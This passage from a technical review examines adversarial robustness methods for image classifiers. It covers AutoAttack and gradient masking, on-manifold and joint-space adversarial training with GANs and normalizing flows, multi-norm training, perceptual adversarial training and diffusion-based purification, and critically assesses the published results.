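where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −2/3 before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive when the classifier gets the image wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

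- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the bound. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
- Auto-PGD on a version of DLR that aims at a chosen wrong class. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong label.
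- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The settings are the same for every classifier, so researchers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten points. Accuracy dropped less for sound defences, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43% to 53.08% for a TRADES network.

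Very large drops are often a sign of gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker but leaves the weakness in place. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard way to guard against this.

### What DMAT's gap may indicate

On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of adversarial training (AT) by 5.1 points and that of DMAT by 10.9. PGD-20 therefore overstates DMAT's pixel robustness by about twice as much as AT's.

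Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) show in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that masking can occur even in TRADES, a widely trusted method. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One run behaved normally, with an accuracy of 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had a higher accuracy under PGD-10, at 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack.

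Most of the extra damage to the second network came from Square Attack, which reduced its accuracy to 12.15%. An attack that uses only output scores shouldn't beat one that uses gradients, so when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. Li and colleagues counted a run as having masked gradients if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its Square Attack accuracy. Seven out of ten runs with their default settings met this criterion, compared with one in ten with the penalty weight, batch size and learning rate that Lau and colleagues used for TRADES.

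DMAT's gap of 10.9 points lies between the gaps of the normal run (4.1) and the masked one (18.3). Lau and colleagues published only the combined AutoAttack figure, so we can't tell whether Square Attack was responsible. A gap of this size can also arise because PGD-20 takes few steps or because cross-entropy is poorly suited to the network. Masking is a reasonable suspicion, but the published figures don't establish it. Repeating the training with several seeds and reporting the four attacks separately would be an easy check.

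The elastic, JPEG and L2 attacks also follow the classifier's gradient, and these tests include no stronger version of any of them. If DMAT's gradients mislead PGD, they may mislead these unseen attacks too, and some of the 10 to 12 points could come from weakened attacks rather than real robustness. Neither group ran AutoAttack on OM-ImageNet.

### An invertible generator and a joint attack

To remove reconstruction error, Lau and colleagues replaced the GAN with a normalizing flow, a generator built from steps that each have an exact inverse. They used Glow, which splits the values into two groups at each step. A coupling layer leaves one group, $a$, unchanged and uses it to alter the other, $b$:

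$$b'=s(a)\,b+t(a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{b'-t(a)}{s(a)} .$$

The networks that compute $s$ and $t$ can be arbitrarily complex, because inverting the layer never requires inverting them. If $a=2$, $b=5$, $s(2)=3$ and $t(2)=1$, the layer leaves $a$ at 2 and changes $b$ to $3 \times 5 + 1 = 16$. The inverse recovers $b$ as $(16 - 1)/3 = 5$. Glow also mixes the channels between coupling layers so that every value eventually changes. Running the flow backward gives the code of any image in one pass, with no search.

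The second change was to the attack. Unlike DMAT, the joint-space threat model allows pixel and latent changes in the same image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ \|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The attack updates $\delta$ and $\lambda$ together, each by the sign of its own gradient, and takes ten steps on CIFAR-10. Each training image yields one attacked image instead of two, so a training update needs 11 passes through the classifier, compared with 22 for DMAT with ten steps per attack.

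Finally, they attacked blends of images. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) had already combined mixup with adversarial training, but that method attacks two images first and blends the results. Blending can weaken the attack. If one perturbation raises a pixel by 4/255 and the other lowers it by 4/255, an equal blend leaves the pixel unchanged. Lau and colleagues reversed the order. They blend first, giving $x_{\text{mix}}=\alpha x_i+(1-\alpha)x_j$, and then attack the blend. The full method, interpolated joint space adversarial training (IJSAT), solves

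$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta,\lambda}\sum_{k\in\{i,j\}}\alpha_k\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat x),y_k)\Big],\quad \hat x=G\big(G^{-1}(x_{\text{mix}})+\lambda\big)+\delta ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i=\alpha$ and $\alpha_j=1-\alpha$ are the two images' shares of the blend.

A flow is most convenient here because training keeps creating new blends, and a GAN would need a slow search to find a code for each one.

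### The link to perceptual distance

Lau and colleagues also proved a lemma that connects their threat model to the neural perceptual threat model, which is the basis of perceptual adversarial training. That model allows any image $\hat x$ whose features are close to those of the original image $x$, meaning that $\|\phi(\hat x)-\phi(x)\|<\eta$ for some feature map $\phi$. In the lemma, they set $\delta=0$ and use the inverse of the flow, $G^{-1}$, as the feature map.

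The proof is a substitution. Because the flow is invertible, every image $\hat x$ equals $G(z+\lambda)$ for some $\lambda$, where $z=G^{-1}(x)$. Then

$$\|G^{-1}(\hat x)-G^{-1}(x)\|=\|z+\lambda-z\|=\|\lambda\| ,$$

so limiting the feature distance and limiting the latent change are the same thing.

The lemma is correct, but it gives no reason to think that distances between Glow's codes match human judgements, because it would hold for any invertible function, including one that scrambles the pixels. It also doesn't cover the joint attack, in which $\delta$ is not zero. Lau and colleagues no longer mention the link in the abstract of the 2023 journal version.

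### Results of the joint method

The next table compares IJSAT with TRADES on both datasets, and with AT or DMAT. PGD takes 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 50 on OM-ImageNet.

| Attack | AT, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | IJSAT, CIFAR-10 | DMAT, OM-ImageNet | TRADES, OM-ImageNet | IJSAT, OM-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.85% | 53.88% | 53.68% | 37.86% | 47.76% | 50.85% |
| AutoAttack | 44.71% | 48.87% | 47.58% | – | – | – |
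| OM-PGD-50 | – | – | – | 20.53% | 10.04% | 23.92% |
| Fog | – | – | – | 31.78% | 26.86% | 32.70% |
| Snow | – | – | – | 51.19% | 51.13% | 57.23% |
| Elastic | 45.16% | 54.73% | 59.74% | 56.09% | 55.57% | 59.95% |
| Gabor | – | – | – | 51.61% | 55.79% | 59.82% |
| JPEG | 26.71% | 32.55% | 30.01% | 14.31% | 10.28% | 22.47% |
| L2 | 18.75% | 22.72% | 23.18% | 51.36% | 46.75% | 56.40% |

On OM-ImageNet, IJSAT beat DMAT under every attack. IJSAT averaged 48.1% accuracy over the six unseen attacks, compared with 42.7% for DMAT. Lau and colleagues didn't include the earlier combination of DMAT and TRADES in their comparison. It averaged 44.3% and did slightly better than IJSAT under the JPEG and latent attacks.

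It isn't clear which generator IJSAT used on OM-ImageNet. The paper says in one place that all models trained by the method used Glow, and in another that OM-ImageNet needs no flow because its codes are already known. If IJSAT trained with Glow, its latent result of 23.92% came against an attack through a different generator, StyleGAN, and that would be stronger evidence of general robustness than DMAT has.

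On CIFAR-10, where the images have no known codes and the flow was needed, IJSAT was roughly level with TRADES, with accuracy five points better under elastic attacks, 2.5 points worse under JPEG and 1.3 points worse under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it led TRADES by seven points under elastic attacks and by less than two under the other attacks.

Lau and colleagues also used the joint attack as a test and called it about as strong as AutoAttack. It left DMAT's accuracy at 36.78% and AT's at 45.71%, both higher than under AutoAttack. In principle the joint attack should be stronger, since setting $\lambda$ to zero turns it into an ordinary pixel attack, so its search must have missed adversarial examples within its reach.

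Nearly all of IJSAT's advantage over AT comes from the joint attack. Adding that attack to AT on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 3.3 points under PGD-20 and 2.8 under AutoAttack. Blending the images as well changed no result by more than 1.3 points. The mixing weights may explain why blending had so little effect. The paper lists a negative parameter for the Beta distribution of $\alpha$, which is impossible and presumably a misprint for Beta(0.1, 0.1). With that distribution, about three-quarters of the blends are more than 95% one image. The one visible benefit of blending was that it stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training.

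The joint attack added less to TRADES, a stronger baseline, raising accuracy by 0.3 points under PGD-20, 0.2 under AutoAttack and 3.9 under elastic attacks.

### How much depends on the generator

When Lau and colleagues replaced the GAN with a flow in the joint attack, accuracy rose from 47.04% to 53.15% under PGD-20 and from 43.10% to 47.47% under AutoAttack. They report a gain of about 14 points under L∞ attacks, but these figures differ by only 6.1 and 4.4 points. The GAN version was less robust to pixel attacks than plain AT, so adding latent perturbations can reduce robustness when the generator is poor.

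DMAT with a flow, which may also have included the joint attack, reached 49.58% accuracy under PGD-20 and 43.37% under AutoAttack, close to AT's 49.85% and 44.71%. Exact reconstruction thus restored almost all the pixel robustness that DMAT had lost.

The results on unseen attacks are less consistent. The last three columns show each network's gain over AT on the same dataset, in percentage points.

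| Network | PGD-20 minus AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAT with GAN, CIFAR-10 | 10.93 | +11.56 | +11.71 | +9.85 |
| DMAT with flow, CIFAR-10 | 6.21 | +14.55 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Joint attack with GAN, CIFAR-10 | 3.94 | −5.81 | −8.08 | +7.34 |
| Joint attack with flow, CIFAR-10 | 5.68 | +14.51 | +2.08 | +3.94 |
| DMAT, CIFAR-100 | 3.15 | −0.12 | −2.81 | −1.74 |

When a flow replaces the GAN, DMAT's gains under JPEG and L2 disappear. Lau and colleagues explain that the GAN's reconstructions differ so much from the originals that training on them happens to help against these attacks. This is possible, because a network trained on images without fine detail may pay less attention to fine patterns. But training on inexact reconstructions doesn't reliably produce the gain, since the joint attack with a GAN also uses them and lost eight points under JPEG.

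The only network with large gains under all three attacks also has an unusually wide gap between its PGD and AutoAttack results. This fits the idea that its gradients mislead attackers. Five networks are too few to confirm this, but running the L2 version of AutoAttack would show whether the L2 gain is real.

The gain against elastic attacks is more reliable, since it remains after the switch to a flow. However, it doesn't seem to require a generator. Interpolated adversarial training, which doesn't use one, reached 59.09% accuracy under elastic attacks, almost the same as DMAT with a flow (59.71%).

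### Larger pixel bounds

A joint attack can change pixels by more than 8/255, because it adds a latent change to the pixel change. The gains might therefore come from training on larger perturbations alone. Lau and colleagues tested this by raising AT's pixel bound.

| Attack | AT, 8/255 | AT, 16/255 | AT, 32/255 | Joint attack with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.85% | 52.78% | 31.67% | 53.15% |
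| AutoAttack | 44.71% | 47.32% | 28.91% | 47.47% |
| Elastic | 45.16% | 47.09% | 21.67% | 59.67% |
| JPEG | 26.76% | 32.97% | 10.06% | 28.79% |
| L2 | 18.75% | 27.02% | 11.06% | 22.69% |

The paper concludes that a larger budget doesn't fully explain the gains. The results for elastic attacks support this, as does clean accuracy, which fell much further when the bound was doubled to 16/255 than with the joint attack. The results for the other attacks are evidence against it, because training with the doubled bound matched the joint attack's pixel robustness and beat it by about four points each under JPEG and L2.

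The bounds tested are also far apart. A bound of 10/255 or 12/255 might have kept more accuracy on clean images and still improved robustness. Choosing a fair bound would require knowing how many levels the latent change typically adds to a pixel, which the paper doesn't report. The latent bound is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.02 in the settings and 0.002 in the discussion of this experiment.

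### What "on-manifold" means for a flow

A flow has an exact inverse, so it can't give two images the same code or leave any code unused. It therefore needs as many latent dimensions as there are pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Lau and colleagues define the manifold information as exact if every image $x$ has a code $z$ with $G(z)=x$, and they take the set of images to be all possible arrays of pixel values. A flow satisfies this definition, but as a result even random static has a code and is on the manifold.

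A flow doesn't provide the lower-dimensional representation that Lin and colleagues meant by "manifold". It reproduces images exactly because it can represent any image, whereas they made OM-ImageNet exact by discarding everything StyleGAN could not produce.

The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold changes then becomes one of degree. Every pixel change corresponds to some latent change, but the latent bound allows larger pixel changes in some directions than in others. Suppose a simple flow has just two directions. The images vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one, a broad pattern of light, and 0.1 along the other, a speckle. If each latent coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, a latent step of 0.02 moves the image by 0.2 along the broad pattern but by only 0.002 along the speckle. The attack can therefore change an image more along common patterns than along rare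 ones. The linear generator in Xiao and colleagues' Gaussian model has the same property, so their argument for latent training doesn't depend on having fewer latent dimensions.

Lau and colleagues attacked the four levels of Glow's latent code one at a time, using a picture of a leopard. Changes at the first level looked like PGD or Gabor noise, and changes at higher levels followed the animal's shape more closely. A latent attack on the whole code therefore includes some of the noise that latent training was supposed to leave to the pixel attack. Lau and colleagues suggest that this mixture is why training through a flow such as Glow helps against varied attacks. If they are right, the benefit comes more from the wide range of patterns than from staying on a manifold.

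Lau and colleagues report that training with latent perturbations alone, even through a flow, does not provide robustness to norm-bounded attacks. The joint method therefore keeps the pixel perturbation $\delta$.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce more realistic and varied images than the GANs in these experiments. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Attackers already use them. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack, which runs the process backward to find a noisy code for a photograph, then changes the code to raise a classifier's loss. Extra loss terms preserve the picture's structure. A later attack applies PGD to Stable Diffusion's latent codes and transfers better to other classifiers than earlier attacks that had no norm bound.

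Using such attacks in training would take a lot of computation. If the model needs 50 steps to make an image, each step of the attack has to run forward and backward through all 50, so a ten-step attack needs 500 passes in each direction for a single training image. Shaar and colleagues avoid this in their attack by using only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but the autoencoder reintroduces reconstruction error.

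Zhou and colleagues trained their detectors of AI-generated images on latent attacks made through a full diffusion model. They reduced the computation by generating the attacked images in advance rather than making new ones for every update.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers of ordinary photographs to align their internal features with those of a diffusion model, alongside the usual adversarial training. Researchers had previously used diffusion models mainly to supply extra training images for AT. The paper reports consistent improvements across datasets and finds that the diffusion features are themselves partly robust. This method avoids the loss of detail that occurs when photographs pass through a generator, but it also omits the latent attack that defines DMAT.

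Training on $x+G(z+\lambda)-G(z)$ would keep that attack with less compute. This uses the subtraction from Khine and colleagues' attack, with a low-dimensional GAN or autoencoder as $G$. Comparing this version of DMAT with AT on the same CIFAR-10 photographs would test latent perturbations without blurring the training images or using a flow whose manifold includes every image.

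## Other defences against attacks outside the norm ball

DMAT is one of several attempts to protect a classifier from more than one kind of attack. The alternatives differ in what they change, and some need no generator.

| Defence | What it alters | Limit on the change | Extra model | Extra work at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAT | Pixels and, separately, a latent code | L∞ norm of each | Generator | None |
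| Multi-norm training | Pixels | Several norms | None | None |
| Perceptual adversarial training | Pixels | Distance between network features | None, or a feature network | None |
| Training on generated variations | The inputs of a generative model | Depends on the model | Generator | None |
| Variation regularisation | Pixels | One norm, plus a penalty on feature changes | None | None |
| Purification | The image, before classification | None | Generator | Running the generator |
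| Latent adversarial training | Hidden activations | A norm on the activations | None | None |

Lau and colleagues compared DMAT with AT, TRADES, AT with mixup, and MART, a form of adversarial training that handles images differently depending on whether the network already mislabels them. On OM-ImageNet, MART averaged 39.8% over the six unseen attacks, against 42.7% for DMAT, but MART did better under PGD-50 (45.43% against 37.86%). All four baselines train only against pixel attacks within a single norm ball. The defences below are meant to cover a wider range of attacks, but they were tested in separate experiments on other datasets and attacks, so their results cannot rank them against DMAT.

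### Training on several norms at once

Classifiers trained against attacks in one norm are still much less accurate under attacks in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under L∞ attacks alone, and L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

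*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two ways to train on several attacks. Both run every attack on every training image. The "avg" strategy trains on all the resulting images, while the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss for each original. The "avg" objective has the same form as DMAT's, apart from a constant factor, but uses another pixel or spatial attack in place of the latent one.

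The three-pixel robin classifier's score starts at 1.5. An L∞ attack of four levels lowers it to −0.7, and an L2 attack of length 6 has nearly the same effect. An L1 attack puts its total change of 10 on the first pixel, which has the largest weight, and lowers the score to −1.5. "Avg" trains on all three images, while "max" trains only on the L1 image.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some pairs of attacks, robustness to one conflicts with robustness to the other. Their proof uses the kind of toy data that Tsipras and colleagues used to study clean accuracy. In the earlier numerical example, the first value matches the class (+1 or −1) in 95% of inputs, and 100 weaker values are centred on 0.25 for class +1 and −0.25 for class −1.

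1. An L∞ attack on class +1 lowers every weak value by 0.5. They are now centred on −0.25, while the first value is still +1 in 95% of inputs.
2. An L1 attack on class −1 has a total budget of 2. It reverses the sign of the first value, which is then +1 in 95% of inputs, and leaves the weak values centred on −0.25.
3. The two sets of attacked inputs now have the same distribution but opposite labels. A classifier that is right on 80% of one set is right on only 20% of the other.

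Therefore, no classifier can average better than random guessing (50% accuracy) against the two attacks on this data. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for L∞ attacks combined with small rotations and translations.

Their results on real images are less extreme. The next table gives those for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ bound of 4/255, an L1 bound of 2,000/255, shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The last row is the accuracy that one network could reach if it did as well on each attack as a network trained against only that attack.

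| Training | Worst of L∞ and L1 | Worst of L∞ and rotation–translation |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Max | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No conflict between attacks | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training on both attacks worked much better than training on L∞ changes alone, though the result was about five points below the no-conflict case. The test used 1,000 images, so the differences between "avg" and "max" could be due to chance. Both strategies were tested only on attacks used in training, so the rotation results don't show whether rotations could replace DMAT's latent attack as protection against unseen attacks.

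On MNIST, networks trained jointly on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks seemed robust to gradient attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer, which had learned to discard pixel values below a threshold near the L∞ bound of 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of zero. An L2 attack could raise one of them to 0.8, past the threshold, but the gradient at zero is also zero, so it doesn't direct PGD to make that change.

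The MNIST networks learned to mask their gradients even though they had trained on strong, multi-step attacks. DMAT's use of multi-step attacks therefore does not guarantee that its gradients are reliable. This matters for its CIFAR-10 results, where accuracy was 10.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

### Attacks that combine two kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh also tested affine attacks, which split one budget between two kinds of change, for example 30% of the L∞ bound and 70% of the maximum rotation.

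Against a linear classifier, an attacker never gains by splitting the budget between two norms. If the full L∞ attack lowers the score by 2 and the full L1 attack lowers it by 3, an even split lowers it by 2.5. Splitting also helped little against neural networks, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L∞ changes with rotations and translations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

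*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) argues that making the two changes share a budget limits the attacker unreasonably, and applies both at full strength instead. This objection is sound when each change is harmless on its own and the label is still clear after both. Lau and colleagues' joint attack also gives latent and pixel changes their full budgets. On CIFAR-10 it lowered DMAT's accuracy more than PGD-20 did, but it also took more steps, so combining the changes may not explain the whole difference.

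### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one that can switch between norms at every step. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), repeats the following procedure:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take one step for each norm. The L∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.
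3. Project each result back into the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

The "max" strategy also selects the worst result, but only after three complete attacks, none of which can build on another's intermediate results. At each step, MSD computes one gradient for all three norms and evaluates the loss once per norm, so it requires less computation than three separate attacks.

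Maini and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with bounds of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. They tested it on 1,000 images with gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
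| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The last column shows union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if every attack on it fails. MSD's union accuracy was 6.4 points higher than that of "avg", but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for "max".

The simpler strategies were also inconsistent. "Max" did better than "avg" on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. In a search over training settings on MNIST, only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

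DMAT adds its two losses, as "avg" does, so it doesn't directly minimise the loss against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two attacks. A "max" version would probably train mostly on latent attacks, because these fool the DMAT network more often than pixel attacks do. That might raise its worst-case accuracy above the current upper limit of 20.53%, while somewhat reducing its robustness to pixel attacks.

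### Cheaper and more recent multi-norm methods

Running every attack on every image takes too much computation as the number of attacks grows. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one attack at random for each update, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. E-AT picks only between L1 and L∞ attacks. At the usual bounds, blends of L1 and L∞ perturbations cover most of the L2 ball, so training on both also gives some protection against L2 attacks.

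Switching norms can undo earlier training. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that an L∞-trained network lost much of its L∞ robustness after a single epoch of training on L1 attacks. Their loss discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\max}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\infty\,\|\,p_1).$$

The first term is the loss on the worse of the two attacked images. The second term measures how much the predicted probabilities under the L1 attack, $p_1$, differ from those under the L∞ attack, $p_\infty$. It uses only images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, so it extends existing robustness to the other norm. When training from scratch, the method also mixes in useful parts of the updates from ordinary training to preserve accuracy on clean images.

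An 18-layer network trained this way from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning stronger networks gave union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Jiang and Singh also report 26.1% accuracy against the worst of several attacks not used in training, so multi-norm training carries over to unseen attacks to some extent. *S2O* (2026) adds to this framework a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy so far at two sets of bounds.

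Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, avoid forcing one set of parameters to handle every norm. They start with an L1-trained network with parameters $\theta_1$ and an L∞-trained network with parameters $\theta_2$, and connect them by a curve:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2 .$$

Training adjusts only $\omega$, the point that bends the curve, so that networks all along the curve resist attacks. Halfway along, the parameters are $\frac{1}{4}\theta_1 + \frac{1}{2}\omega + \frac{1}{4}\theta_2$. Networks near each end are best at resisting attacks in that end's norm, while robustness to L2 attacks peaks in between. Zhang and Wang take several networks from the curve as "experts", share most layers between them, and add small routers that choose an expert for each input.

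An attacker could try to steer an image to the expert least able to handle it, so the defence excludes networks that are too weak under any one norm. Its union accuracy was higher than the strongest baseline's by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100. The baselines include MSD, which the defence also uses to train the curve.

### Training on 21 attacks

Multi-attack training can also include non-Lp attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained on 21 attacks: L∞, L2, L1, a perceptual attack, and 17 others from the benchmark of unforeseen attacks, including fog, snow, elastic, Gabor and JPEG.

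Calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS) runs one attack per update. It favours attacks whose loss has recently been falling or that seem to help defend against other attacks, but it occasionally tries neglected ones. The table compares CAS on CIFAR-10 with choosing attacks at random (SAT) and with averaging the losses of all the attacks. Training times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Clean | Mean over three norms | Mean over 18 other attacks | Training time |
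|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained network at the start | 82.90% | 31.13% | 35.88% | – |
| Random choice | 84.62% | 53.81% | 49.00% | 2,387 s |
| All attacks, averaged | 84.56% | 53.47% | 49.46% | 47,241 s |
| CAS | 85.26% | 52.91% | 50.67% | 2,408 s |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the attacks, however they are chosen. CAS beat random choice by only 0.4 points in overall robust accuracy, about the size of the variation between runs. Averaging all the losses took 20 times as long and was no more accurate. DMAT might therefore keep most of its benefit if it alternated between pixel and latent attacks, which would roughly halve the computation per update.

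Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on each attack separately. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most of the other attacks, but training on the other attacks usually reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. As they added more attacks to CAS, accuracy against snow, Gabor and JPEG hardly changed. This is some evidence against the view that any varied set of attacks would give DMAT's gains. But the comparison doesn't include DMAT, and the table covers only attacks the network had trained on.

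### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced perceptual adversarial training in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021) to try to defend against many attacks at once. Feizi also helped develop DMAT. The method trains on attacks from the neural perceptual threat model, which limits the distance a network's features can move but not how much each pixel can change.

The features are the normalised outputs of several layers, much as in LPIPS, and can come from a separate network or from the classifier itself. A slight warp or colour shift may change many pixels by more than 8/255 but change the features only a little, so this threat model can include images that a norm ball excludes.

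The feature limit has a complicated shape, so projection is harder than in ordinary PGD, which only clips each pixel. One version of the attack treats the features as linear near the current image. Another subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the image exceeds the limit, and training uses a fast version of this second attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 with L∞, L2, JPEG, recolouring and spatial attacks. They report that it more than doubled the accuracy of the next best model against the worst of the five attacks, without training on any of them. In a study with human viewers, they also found that the feature distance agreed well with how noticeable the changes seemed.

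DMAT also uses LPIPS, but only to find the code for each photograph before training begins. Perceptual training starts from the photograph itself, so it avoids the detail lost when a generator reconstructs the image. But it depends on the feature network. If that network is insensitive to some visible change, the attacker can make the change freely, and the original label may no longer be correct.

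Lau and colleagues compared a fast form of perceptual training with other methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of random corruption. Fast perceptual training reached 82.4% accuracy, below L∞ training (82.7%) and L2 training (83.4%). A relaxed form of LPIPS training reached 84.1%, and their own joint-space method 84.6%. The comparison doesn't include DMAT. Random corruptions are a weaker test than attacks, so these results don't contradict those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

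### Training on generated variations

Gowal, Qin and colleagues used StyleGAN for adversarial training before DMAT, in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019). They divided an image's latent code into a part that should determine the label and a part that should not. The attack keeps the first part and searches the codes of other images for the most harmful replacement for the second. In a portrait, this can change the make-up or skin tone without changing the expression.

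DMAT lets every coordinate of the code move, but only by 0.02. Gowal and colleagues allow much larger changes and rely on the division of the code to preserve the label. If the division is imperfect, replacing part of the code might also alter a smile that the classifier is supposed to detect. They report that training on the resulting images reduced a smile detector's error rate by 21%. This is evidence of better accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't establish resistance to an attacker.

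Model-based training learns one kind of natural variation from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to the approach. An image-translation network $G(x,\delta)$ learns, for example, to turn a photograph taken in clear weather into one of the same scene in snow, where $\delta$ controls how the snow looks. The classifier then trains on

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y)\Big].$$

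The search can use gradients, as PGD does, or try several random values of $\delta$ and keep the worst. The objective resembles that of on-manifold adversarial training, but $\delta$ describes one chosen variation instead of everything the generator can change.

The method needs pictures that show the variation, so it is better suited to known hazards such as bad weather than to attacks nobody has anticipated. The learned variation can carry over to other data, and some of Robey's experiments reuse a translation network on datasets it was not trained on. As with DMAT, training the extra network adds computation, and the network's errors end up in the classifier's training images.

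### Regularisation for unforeseen attacks

Instead of searching a larger set of images, a defence can make the classifier less sensitive within the set it already searches. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, added a penalty called variation regularisation to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

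Here $x'$ and $x''$ are altered versions of the same image within the norm ball, and $h$ gives the classifier's features. The ordinary loss only trains the classifier to give the right label. The penalty also trains it to avoid producing very different features for any two altered versions, even if it labels both correctly.

The reasoning is the same as for the similar penalty that Dai and colleagues tested in 2025. Keeping the features steady inside the norm ball may also keep them steady under other attacks. Dai and colleagues' penalty tripled accuracy under spatial warping, but accuracy under the worst of 12 attacks remained very low.

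The penalty requires a second search over pairs of images, but no generator or reconstructed photographs. It can also be combined with other threat models. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal got their best results against unforeseen attacks by adding it to perceptual adversarial training, and its form would also allow it to be added to DMAT's latent loss.

### Purification

Purification cleans the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (Chellappa later worked on DMAT) introduced DefenseGAN in 2018. It searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. If an attack has pushed the image off the manifold, this projection should bring it back, without any information about which attack was used.

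Projection cannot remove an attack that stays on the manifold, because the generator can produce the attacked image. The attack by Jalal and colleagues left DefenseGAN with almost no robustness.

Diffusion models renewed interest in the idea. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues add random noise to the input and then use a diffusion model to remove it:

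$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a_t$ is the share of the image's variance that remains. The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the attack but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. They reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ bound of 8/255, with a classifier that had no adversarial training.

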